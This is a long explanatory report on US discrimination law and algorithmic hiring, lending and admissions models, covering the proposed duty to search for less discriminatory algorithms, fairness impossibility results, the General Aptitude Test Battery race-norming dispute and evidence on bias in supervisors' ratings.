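Under this duty, a firm defending its model in a lawsuit would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. Regulators would also require searches during development, whether or not anyone sued. A reasonable search would include collecting or estimating demographic data, testing the model before and during its use, trying alternatives, adopting a suitable one and recording why the search stopped. How much the firm had to spend would depend on the cost of each step, the practice of its industry and the size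 of the disparity.

The proposal covers employment, housing and credit but not admissions. Black and colleagues also think some models are so flawed that firms should not use them, and that the best remedy is sometimes a method that doesn't use an algorithm.

### How a search works

A developer could carry out a search in six steps:

1. Choose a baseline, usually the model the firm uses or plans to use, and measure its accuracy and the gap between the groups' selection rates.
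2. Decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose and still count as equivalent. Black and colleagues call this tolerance epsilon and would set it by asking whether the firm would notice the difference in practice.
3. Train many candidates. The developer can remove or add inputs, use different samples of the data, change the settings or the random starting point, or add a penalty for disparity to the training objective.
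4. Plot each candidate's accuracy against its disparity.
5. Take the candidates within the tolerance and pick the one with the smallest gap.
6. Test that model on records that played no part in training or choosing it.

Suppose the lender with Model 1 allows a loss of half a percentage point and gets these results:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Model 1) | 80.0% | 20 points |
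| Different random starting point | 80.1% | 17 points |
| One input removed | 79.7% | 11 points |
| Penalty for disparity in training | 77.0% | 4 points |

The second model beats the baseline on both measures, so the lender loses no accuracy by switching. The third is within the tolerance and has a much smaller gap, so the lender would choose it. The fourth loses too much accuracy to count as equivalent. Black and colleagues leave open whether the law should sometimes require a firm to adopt a model like the fourth despite its lower accuracy.

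The last step matters because the chosen model's gap is probably small partly by luck. On new applicants, the gap might be 13 points instead of 11. With 1,000 test applicants, chance alone can also move a measured accuracy rate of 80 percent by about 2.5 points in either direction. Testing both models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise, but a small firm may still be unable to detect a half-point loss in accuracy.

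A search can also help one group at another's expense. Black and colleagues point out that a model with a smaller gap between white and Black applicants may have a larger one between white and Hispanic applicants, so the developer has to check every group the law protects.

Searching among models that predict the same label does not correct a faulty label. In the original worked example, the employer's model predicts the supervisors' ratings perfectly, and dropping the postcode lowers measured accuracy by 15 points. A search that allows a loss of only half a point would therefore reject the fairer model, and the employer would have a record of having looked for one. Black and colleagues treat the choice of what to predict as part of development, so their version of the search could include other labels. But accuracy rates for different labels are not directly comparable, and the employer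 would first have to decide which label it trusts.

### Using race and sex data only for testing

The developer needs the applicants' race and sex, or at least good estimates of them, to measure a disparity. But the developer can keep these traits in a separate file, train every candidate model without them, and use the file only to compare selection rates. The deployed model then uses the same types of information about every applicant, whatever their race, and gives identical scores to applicants with identical inputs.

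Training a model with a penalty for disparity requires protected data, even if the finished model does not use it. A broad search can use protected data only for testing, which is partly why Black and colleagues prefer it. They think this use should not raise disparate-treatment concerns, though others object to choosing a model for its racial effects at all.

Many firms do not have data on race. Chien and colleagues describe a common substitute, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and address with census figures to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements used a version of this method. The estimates are less reliable than recorded data, so a small measured reduction in disparity may not be real.

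### What accuracy and base rates allow

A firm may object that some conflict between accuracy and equal selection is mathematically unavoidable. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) worked out when this is true. Barocas also proposed the duty to search, with four coauthors.

Whether an equally accurate model with less disparate impact exists depends on the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified. If the base rates differ, a perfect model selects the groups at different rates. To equalise the selection rates, the firm must reject qualified people from the group with the higher base rate or accept unqualified people from the other.

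Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness, or utility, as the share of qualified people it accepts minus λ times the share of unqualified people it accepts, where λ is the weight the firm gives to the second kind of mistake. A perfect model has a utility of 1. The highest utility possible with no disparity is:

1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the groups' base rates, with *r*₁ the higher. The formula uses whichever of the two kinds of mistake reduces accuracy less.

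In the version of the worked example with inherited disadvantage, 50 of 100 people in group A and 35 of 100 in group B can do the job. If λ is 1, the way to equalise selection that loses the least utility is to accept 15 unqualified people from group B, who are 13 percent of the 115 unqualified applicants. The highest utility without disparity is therefore 0.87. With 15 mistakes among 200 people, accuracy is 92.5 percent. If a model is more accurate than that, no equally accurate model can eliminate the disparity, though one might reduce it. A model that is 80 percent accurate is well below that limit, so it is mathematically possible for an equally accurate model to have no disparity.

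The employer in that example had a perfect skills test, which puts it well above the threshold, but few real models are nearly that accurate. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit is unlikely to give a firm a sound defence in realistic cases. But their proof allows a decision rule to select individuals by their true outcomes, which are not available to any real model. The proof refutes the claim that a trade-off is always unavoidable, but they acknowledge that it does not show that a developer can find a model without one.

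### Why a model that looks better may not be

Once a firm has used a model for a while, a plaintiff may have information that the developer lacked, including the applicants the firm scored. Laufer and colleagues show how this can produce an alternative that only appears to be better. For example, a rule could accept only the people in the training data who turned out well, then accept every later applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the training data and show no disparity among later applicants, but it would be useless to the firm. A complex model can memorise its training data in a less obvious way and look just as good.

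Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on records it has not seen. In a lawsuit there may be no such records left, since the plaintiff could have used all the available data to build the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative can work. A court has to ask whether it is reasonable to expect the proposed model to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. If the proposed model is much more complex than the firm's, the court has reason to doubt its results.

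An alternative model can be sensible to adopt but unfair to use as evidence against a firm that didn't choose it. Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and the other later turns out to have a smaller disparity among the people who apply. With enough similar models, a plaintiff will almost always find one that did better in hindsight. Laufer and colleagues would therefore use only the data available before deployment to judge whether the firm did something wrong. A court choosing a better model for the future should use all the data, including what came later.

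### How hard the search is and when to stop

Finding the least discriminatory model can be impractical. If a firm sorts applicants into 30 types and decides which types to accept, it has more than a billion possible rules. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fairer rule with the same utility exists is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case efficiently. They also showed that a firm with full information about its applicants can quickly find a rule very close to the best. If an alternative has to improve on the firm's model by a meaningful margin, computational difficulty is therefore a weak reason for not searching for one.

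They tried a simple search on two standard datasets. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions on random samples of the same data, sampled up to 100 of them, and picked the one with the smallest disparity. The task in the first dataset was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the search reduced disparity on new data by about 1 percentage point and slightly increased utility. For single decision trees, it reduced disparity by 4.5 points with no clear loss of utility. For logistic regression, it reduced disparity by 1.7 points but with a significant loss of utility. The second dataset, on German borrowers, was small and had little initial disparity, and no method produced a significant improvement. These results support a duty to try but give no reason to expect a large improvement from retraining alone.

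Critics worry that a duty to search would never end, because one more attempt might always find a better model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The firm sets a cost for training another model and a value for reducing disparity. It keeps training models until it can show, for example with 95 percent confidence, that the expected benefit of one more is below the cost.

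The simplest version multiplies the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat it. After *t* models, that limit is:

1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>

where δ is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the expected benefit of another model is at most 0.73 points after 101 models and 0.1 points after 1,001. The rule is cautious because it assumes that any better model might remove the gap completely.

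In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual benefits became small much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percent. The best and worst models often differed by about 20 percent in disparity but usually by less than 5 percent in accuracy. Training roughly four million models would have cost about $165 on rented computers. However, each model was trained on only part of a 3,000-record sample. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on the much larger datasets common in lending to vary less and cost more. The rule also covers only repeated runs of one training process, so it can't show that a firm should have stopped looking for better inputs or labels.

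### How a plaintiff could show that an alternative exists

As long as the burden stays on plaintiffs, they need a way to meet it without the firm's resources. Cen and colleagues propose that plaintiffs show a better model exists without training one. Their method uses the Pareto frontier, the curve of the lowest possible prediction error at each level of disparity. If the firm's model lies far from this curve, a fairer model with the same error must exist.

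Tracing the frontier for a large model would normally mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the frontier moves as models and datasets grow:

lowest error at gap Δ = *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*<sup>*C*₃</sup> + *C*₂/*D*<sup>*C*₄</sup> + *S*(Δ)

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of training records. *S*(Δ) is a curve that depends on the gap and three more constants. A larger model or dataset lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape, so a plaintiff can learn the shape from small models.

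She would train several small models, in principle as few as seven, each with a different penalty for disparity, and plot their errors and gaps. She would then fit the seven constants to the lower edge of the plot and use the sizes of the firm's model and dataset to predict the model's frontier. She would still need those two sizes, test data and a small sample of the training data from the firm, but not the model itself.

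Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data, with 10,000 records of 20 inputs each. It matched the measured frontiers well when they varied the size of the model, but they did not vary the amount of data. Several sets of constants fitted the same points. Cen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve that lies below every measured point, since no trained model can beat the true frontier. That choice would also make the firm's model look worse, so the firm's expert would surely prefer a different curve.

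Courts have required evidence that an alternative would reduce the disparity and have rejected speculative alternatives, so a predicted curve may not satisfy them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a plaintiff could also use the result to persuade a judge to order access to the firm's data or model. This use seems more promising, because a judge could grant access without accepting the curve as proof.

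### Who has to search

Title VII puts the burden of demonstrating an alternative on the plaintiff. Black and colleagues argue that the employer has a related burden one step earlier, when it defends its practice as a business necessity. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. The Supreme Court introduced the plaintiff's separate step four years later in *Albemarle*, but did not reject the approach in *Robinson*.

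Some courts continued to consider alternatives when assessing the employer's defence. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a ban on beards for pizza delivery drivers excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The employer lost because it could easily have exempted them. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines support the view more directly, since they require an employer's validation study to include an investigation of suitable alternatives and a reasonable effort to become aware of them.

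This reading is plausible, but no court has applied it to an algorithm, and judges who adopted it would have to find in the second step a duty that Congress appears to have assigned to the third. An exemption for drivers who can't shave is also much easier to identify than a better model among thousands. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines as planned, the argument will lose its clearest support.

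In housing cases, courts long disagreed about which side had to prove whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. HUD put the burden on plaintiffs in 2013, explaining that neither side would then have to prove a negative. A duty to make a reasonable search largely avoids that problem, because the firm has to show only what it tried. New Jersey's rule requires a firm to prove that no such alternative existed, which it might never be able to do for a complex model.

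Cases that settle leave these questions open. Chien and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which Black homeowners accused State Farm of using software that subjected their insurance claims to greater scrutiny. In their complaint, the homeowners ask whether a "substantially equally or more valid" method would have reduced the impact. In an earlier case over insurance prices, Allstate denied discriminating but agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm. The settlement documents do not describe how Allstate developed the replacement, so they give other firms little guidance.

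### How much loss "equally effective" allows

In 1988 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, for four of the nine justices, that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative is "equally as effective" as the employer's practice. A majority adopted this wording in *Wards Cove* the next year. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues infer from this that an alternative need only be comparable and may cost the employer something. Their inference is reasonable, but the Supreme Court had not clearly defined an alternative by that date, so the Act left the standard unsettled.

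Lower courts have since worded the standard both strictly and loosely. *Lorillard* held that the expense of changing a practice does not by itself justify keeping it, and the EEOC reasoned in 1971 that a larger impact justifies a larger expense. HUD rejected the "equally effective" standard in 2013, tried to adopt it in 2020 and rejected it again in 2023. The Office of Legal Counsel's "just as well" standard is among the strictest.

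Even a strict standard needs to allow for very small differences in accuracy between models. Black and colleagues give the example of two models with accuracy rates of 97.8989 and 97.8990 percent, a difference of one decision in a million. If a rule treated the second model as better, a firm could keep any disparity because of a difference it could never notice. The Federal Housing Finance Agency went a little further in a 2021 bulletin to the mortgage companies it regulates. The bulletin said that a model without a particular input would count as a less discriminatory alternative if that input only marginally improved the prediction of risk but caused a significant disparate impact.

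The parties also have to agree on what the model is supposed to achieve, because equally accurate models may not be equally valuable to the firm. Suppose a default costs a lender $5,000 and refusing a sound borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. Models 1 and 2 each make 20 mistakes of each kind, so each model's mistakes cost $120,000. Another model with 30 defaults and 10 refusals of sound borrowers is just as accurate, but its mistakes cost $160,000. The lender could fairly reject that model, provided it had chosen its own by the same measure.

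### Whether failing to search is a fault

Under Title VII, a plaintiff who relies on an alternative must show that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. An employer that has never looked for alternatives can argue that it has not refused one. If courts accept this argument, employers benefit from not looking. Black and colleagues propose a duty to search that would reverse this incentive, because a firm that had not searched would fail at the earlier step of justifying its model.

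A badly designed duty to search could again discourage developers from testing more models. Some scholars have suggested holding firms responsible for less discriminatory models that they considered and rejected. In the experiments by Laufer and colleagues, when the random-forest search resampled the training records, it picked the model that turned out to have the smallest disparity on new data only 37 percent of the time. In the other runs, an honest developer would have rejected a model that later proved fairer. Punishing the developer for this would make it safer to test fewer models.

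A court could instead judge the search by what the developer knew at the time, using its records of the candidate models, the accuracy tolerance and the reason for stopping. The developer would be at fault if it did not search reasonably, or if it found a clearly better model and ignored it. If a plaintiff later found an improvement that the developer could not have foreseen, the court could still order the developer to adopt it from then on.

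## The view that the balance is a public choice and not a technical one

A lender can use a search to find which combinations of accuracy and disparity are available, but not to decide which one to choose. In the earlier example, the model trained with a penalty for disparity cut the gap in selection rates from 20 points to 4 but was three points less accurate. For 200 applicants, switching to it means six more mistakes and a much more even division of loans. Calculation can't settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how much a wrongly refused loan matters compared with a default, and on how much it matters which group bears the mistakes.

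People who hold the fourth view want a legislature, or another body that answers to the public, to make this choice openly. Otherwise the developer makes it, often without noticing. Kasy (2024) argues more generally, in *The Political Economy of AI*, that every AI system creates winners and losers because it maximises one measurable objective, while people have different objectives. Kasy concludes that algorithms, data and computing infrastructure need democratic control.

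### Why one score cannot be fair in every sense

Mathematics does not supply a single definition of a fair score, which makes the choice harder to avoid. In the version of the worked example with inherited disadvantage, 50 of 100 people in group A and 35 of 100 in group B can do the job. A more realistic skills test than the perfect one in that example might give each applicant a high or a low score, with 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers in each group able to do the job.

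| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 50 (40 capable) | 25 (20 capable) |
| Low scorers | 50 (10 capable) | 75 (15 capable) |
| Capable people with a low score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Incapable people with a high score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

This score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of success in either group. But an employer who hires all the high scorers rejects 20 percent of the capable people in group A and 43 percent of those in group B. The employer also hires a larger share of the incapable people in group A than in group B.

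Suppose the employer wants capable people in group B to have the same chance of being hired as those in group A. It must then hire 28 of the 35 capable people in group B instead of 20. It can't tell which of the 75 low scorers are capable, so it has to hire about 40 of them at random to get eight more who are. That makes 65 hires from group B, of whom 37 can't do the job. Those 37 are 57 percent of the incapable people in group B, compared with 20 percent in group A, so equalising the rate at which capable people are rejected has reversed the gap in the rate at which incapable people are hired.

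Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities. In hiring terms it is:

share of incapable people hired = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, *v* is the share of hires who are capable and *m* is the share of capable people the employer rejects. The result is 0.20 for group A (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 0.08 for group B (0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57). If *v* is the same for both groups but *p* differs, at least one of the error rates must also differ.

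The equation explained a public dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, a score that satisfied Northpointe's test could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

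Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that capable people have the same average score in both groups, and that incapable people also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

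The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores must average out to the group's base rate. If capable people average *x* and incapable people average *y* in both groups, the example requires 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 for group A and 0.35*x* + 0.65*y* = 0.35 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They did not recommend which condition to give up. Their result applies to human judges as much as to software.

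### What the result means for the law

The theorem leaves it possible to obey American discrimination law, because the law does not require all these equalities. In the example, the selection rates are 50 and 25 percent, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule and has to justify its test. If a statute demanded equality on every measure, no imperfect model could comply with it when base rates differ.

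The theorem matters more for how judges interpret evidence. An employer will cite its model's calibration, and a plaintiff will cite the capable people the model rejected. Both can be right, so a judge who expects one of them to be mistaken will be misled. Unequal error rates do not prove that a developer built a model badly, because an accurate model produces them whenever the groups' risks differ. Calibration does not prove that a model is fair, either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people in poorer neighbourhoods.

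The theorem does not justify a gap of any particular size either. With a better test, where 90 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers could do the job, the employer would reject 10 percent of capable people in group A and 20 percent in group B, which would more than halve the gap. The theorem also takes the base rates as given. If they differ only because of label errors, as in the original worked example, correcting the labels would remove the conflict.

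### Separating prediction from decision

Some economists want to confine the public choice to setting the cut-offs. The developer would first estimate each applicant's outcome as accurately as possible, using all the data, and a decision-maker would then set cut-offs to serve an explicit social aim. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but not how it makes them. In their college admissions example, including race among the inputs could improve both equity and efficiency.

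Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) formalise the idea in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. In their model, society gives each group a weight, ψ, and values accepting an applicant at ψ times the applicant's expected outcome. When places are limited, the best rule is to accept the applicants with the highest values first. If group A has a weight of 1 and group B a weight of 1.25, a group B applicant with a 64 percent chance of success ranks equally with a group A applicant with an 80 percent chance. Changing the weights changes who is accepted but gives no reason to discard information, so the prediction stays the same.

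Corbett-Davies and Goel also favour the most accurate estimates, but they usually start from a single cut-off, so that people with the same risk get the same treatment. They would consider different standards when a decision has wider effects, for example on the long-run distribution of wealth or on what students learn from a diverse class.

This approach is attractive because it turns a hidden judgement into a number people can argue about. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) makes this case, noting that whoever chooses the formula has to justify how it balances equity and efficiency. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) works backwards from a given allocation to the weights that would make it the best one. An employer who ranks everyone by score has in effect chosen equal weights, even if nobody at the company discussed the choice.

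In hiring, the approach conflicts with the 1991 ban on using different cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests. It also assumes agreement about the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and cite the health-care software that predicted cost instead of illness. They argue that even biased records are worth using if they contain some information. But without a separate estimate of the label error, anyone who sets a social weight to correct for it is guessing.

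Most employers and lenders are private firms, and some may be prejudiced. Rambachan and colleagues would have these firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule to a regulator, which could then let them use any input that predicts the outcome. In their model, this eliminates discrimination because the regulator can see what predicts performance and require prejudiced firms to decide as others do. The model assumes that groups with the same observed characteristics do not differ on average, and that firms and society want the same outcome. It also requires much fuller disclosure than plaintiffs usually get.

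### The case against predicting individuals

The separation proposal assumes that an organisation should start by predicting how each person will turn out. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject that starting point for many decisions. They define "predictive optimization" as decision-making that relies on machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

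Some of these flaws are familiar, such as an outcome label that differs from what the organisation cares about. Others would remain even if the label were right. A college may reject an applicant because it correctly predicts that she will drop out, when it needed to know that a bursary would keep her enrolled. A prediction can also change the outcome. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of unemployment, where a seemingly accurate prediction of high risk can become self-fulfilling.

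Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and concluded that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", because its flaws undermine developers' claims that it is accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues' presumption against such models goes further than disparate-impact law, because a firm would have to justify its model even if the model selected every group at the same rate.

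The argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. A college that can offer help has an alternative to either predicting failure or ignoring it. But an employer with 50 jobs and 200 applicants has to reject 150 people, and a manager who interviews the applicants is also predicting, with many of the same flaws. A formal test can improve on the manager's judgement, as it did at the retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied. Even if the employer drew lots among everyone above a pass mark, someone would still have to set the pass mark.

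Other researchers would keep prediction but judge it by its consequences. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) calls for learning algorithms that account for the economic setting in which they operate, instead of maximising accuracy in the hope that society benefits. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly argues for evaluating a system as an intervention rather than as an isolated prediction task. Both approaches still require someone to decide which consequences count.

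### The General Aptitude Test Battery

American officials faced this choice long before machine learning. Starting in 1947, the U.S. Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, used the General Aptitude Test Battery to help state offices decide which job seekers to send to employers. The test measured cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. For decades, offices used versions of it for about 450 occupations, with low pass marks. The Service then concluded from new research that the test could predict performance in almost any job, and in 1981 it began encouraging states to rank applicants by score.

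Ranking all applicants together would have shut out many minority applicants. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, so the average Black applicant scored at about the 16th percentile of white applicants. The Service therefore compared each person only with others in the same group: Black, Hispanic or everyone else. Gottfredson's critical 1994 article, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, reports that for many skilled jobs a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

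Offices then referred people in order of these percentiles, so each group got about its share of referrals. Applicants did not know about the adjustment, and employers did not learn how the offices had compiled the scores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. About 30 states eventually used the system, though no office used it for most of its referrals, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), which reprints the department's 1991 policy notice.

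In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the practice as intentional racial discrimination. The two departments agreed to stop expanding it until a National Research Council committee had reviewed it. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, traces the dispute to two readings of the same ideals. Opponents of preferences appealed to equal treatment under the law, individual merit and colour-blind rules. Supporters replied that fair competition requires more equal life chances, which centuries of legal subordination had denied Black Americans.

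### Who should bear the cost of an imperfect test

The committee estimated that scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38 percent chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th has a 62 percent chance. If anything, the test slightly overestimated how well Black workers would do on the job.

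The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the chapter that contains the committee's main argument, compares several ways of using the scores. These figures come from a smaller set of studies in which the test predicted less well:

| Referral rule | Correlation with job performance | Minority applicants referred when 20% of the majority are |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% |
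| Percentile within group | 0.20 | 20% |
| Score adjusted for the test's imperfection | 0.20 | 19% |

Ranking by raw score thus improved accuracy very little but cut minority referrals by four-fifths. The committee called this impact "out of all proportion" to the gain. It recognised that the loss from adjusting scores would be larger when an employer had 10 or 20 good candidates for each job. The same would be true if the test did overestimate minority workers' performance, in which case the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

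The committee used a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters to show how a test's errors affect each group. Among carpenters whom supervisors rated good, 15 percent of the white and 50 percent of the Black workers failed the test. But among those who passed, 13 percent of the white and 38 percent of the Black workers were poor at the job. The first comparison makes the test look unfair to Black carpenters, and the second makes it look unfair to white ones. The committee explained that a test can satisfy both ideas of fairness only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved essentially the same result 27 years later.

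An imperfect test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race more often than high scorers, so these errors affect a group with a lower average score more. The committee concluded that "the inadequacies of the technology should not fall more heavily" on groups that discrimination had already burdened. It therefore chose to recommend that the Service continue to adjust scores.

The third rule in the table bases the size of its adjustment on this reasoning. It adds (1 − *r*²) × *m* to each minority applicant's score, where *r* is the correlation between score and performance and *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores. The rule closes 91 percent of the gap when the correlation is 0.3, but would close none of it with a perfect test, because there would be no errors to share.

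The committee also wanted to end the secrecy. It proposed telling employers each applicant's percentile, the group used for comparison, and the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. As a compromise, it suggested that offices refer everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking, so that nobody would lose a referral. Employers would then have to decide how to balance predicted performance and representation.

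### Gottfredson's objection and the ban of 1991

Gottfredson, a psychologist who had campaigned against the practice, accused the committee of presenting a political decision as a scientific one. She reworked the carpenters' figures to show what it had left out. If scores were adjusted so that good Black and white carpenters passed at similar rates, two good Black carpenters would fail instead of eight, but 17 poor ones would pass instead of five. The test would then classify 26 of the 45 Black carpenters correctly, down from 32. She wanted the committee to state how much it valued avoiding each kind of error for each group.

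She was right that statistics could not settle which of the two ideas of fairness to adopt, and the committee obscured this by calling its adjustments scientifically justified. But she overstated her case in writing that the committee gave no weight to the interests of higher-scoring groups, since the combined referral plan was meant to protect them. Her figures also come from a simulation of the adjustment on only 45 people, which treats the supervisors' ratings as correct. National Academies researchers noted that almost all the studies comparing the test's validity by race relied on such ratings. If supervisors marked down good Black workers, some of the 17 people counted as poor carpenters were not.

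In July 1990 the Labor Department proposed to suspend the test for about two years while it did more research. It received 1,523 responses, and many employers, unions and professional testing organisations objected because they wanted to keep using the test. Meanwhile, Congress was debating the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1991. According to Gottfredson, its sponsors were trying to show that it was not a quota bill, and they accepted a ban on score adjustments after the committee's idea of fairness appeared in the legislative history of a bill the President had vetoed. The ban met almost no opposition.

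The U.S. Department of Labor announced in December 1991 that the new Act "obviates the decision" on whether to keep adjusting scores, and ended the practice immediately. Uhalde (1993), a senior department official, later confirmed that states could keep using the test, but not as the only basis for referrals. The department also planned to spend $6 million improving the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. A later review, the National Academies' *Developing New Norms*, still listed modest validity and high adverse impact among the test's problems.

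Congress made a public choice about the method, but not about who should bear the errors of an imperfect test. It banned the score adjustments that, as even Gottfredson accepted, equalised referrals with the least loss of accuracy. The same Act strengthened disparate-impact law, so an employer could face a claim for ranking people by raw score but would break the ban by adjusting the scores.

### Whether legislatures can make the choice

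The episode supports the view's claim that these choices are political, but gives less reason to trust legislatures to make them. Lawmakers can be vague, as Congress was when it left "business necessity" undefined. They may also listen mainly to organised interests. The companies that sell and use models can afford lobbyists, while applicants often don't know that a model rejected them. Colorado's legislature replaced its duty of care before it took effect.

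Defenders reply that if a statute does not address the balance, the developer or employer still decides who bears the errors by setting a tolerance or a cut-off, and voters cannot remove a developer. A legislature could require firms to publish the weights or cut-offs they use, and give an agency power to review them, without setting a number for every job.

Majority rule is a harder problem for this view, because anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities. A vote on how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity may go against the smaller group. Defenders can answer that constitutional rights and courts limit what a majority may decide. That answer is weaker when the meaning of the Constitution is in dispute, as it is in the Office of Legal Counsel's attack on disparate impact.

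Openness also makes an adjustment easier to challenge. Adjusting scores within groups lasted about ten years while few people knew about it, but became illegal less than a year after the press took it up. An explicit weight for each racial group would probably attract a lawsuit immediately. But the secrecy also did damage. The committee said it was deceptive to report adjusted scores to applicants, and the ban that followed covered the disclosed, more limited adjustment as well as the hidden one.

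The public can choose the balance well only if it has good figures on the effects of each option. The committee could estimate the losses each referral rule would cause because the Employment Service had accumulated about 750 validity studies. Few legislatures have similar evidence for today's hiring and lending models, which firms can change at any time. Defenders of the public-choice view accept this and want the law to require the measurements. They add that a legislature that waits for perfect outcome labels leaves the current balance in place, regardless of who set it.

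## How far past discrimination distorts recorded outcomes in hiring, credit and admissions

The four views depend on different assumptions about how accurate real labels are, which is a factual question. Correcting labels helps only where the records misdescribe people. How often they do varies by field, because supervisors' opinions, missed payments and college grades mislead in different ways.

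### Supervisors' ratings

Employers often train and validate hiring models on supervisors' ratings, the outcome most open to prejudice. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) combined 572 comparisons covering about 110,000 workers. White workers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average, which puts the average Black worker at about the 39th percentile of white workers.

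If supervisors unfairly mark Black workers down, ratings should show a larger racial gap than output counts, attendance records or test results do. McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.28 in ratings and 0.22 in the more objective measures, so most of the gap in ratings also appeared in the objective measures. Earlier reviews reached conflicting results. *Fairness in Personnel Selection* (Whitener and Martocchio, 1992) found a gap of 0.28 between white and non-white workers in ratings but almost none in objective results. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) compared both kinds of measure for the same employees and, by McKay and McDaniel's account, found almost identical gaps. Part of the disagreement probably comes from which measures count as objective, since McKay and McDaniel found a gap of 0.53 on job-knowledge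 tests but only 0.09 for absences.

These figures allow a rough estimate of label error. Suppose a "good" rating is one above the white median. With a ratings gap of 0.28, about 39 percent of Black workers get one. If the objective gap of 0.22 reflects true performance, 41 percent deserve one, so supervisors mark down about 6 percent of those deserving workers. If the groups perform equally, 50 percent deserve one and supervisors mark down 22 percent of them. Both estimates are below the 30 percent in the worked example, but even 6 percent would exclude group B if the employer ranked strictly by score.

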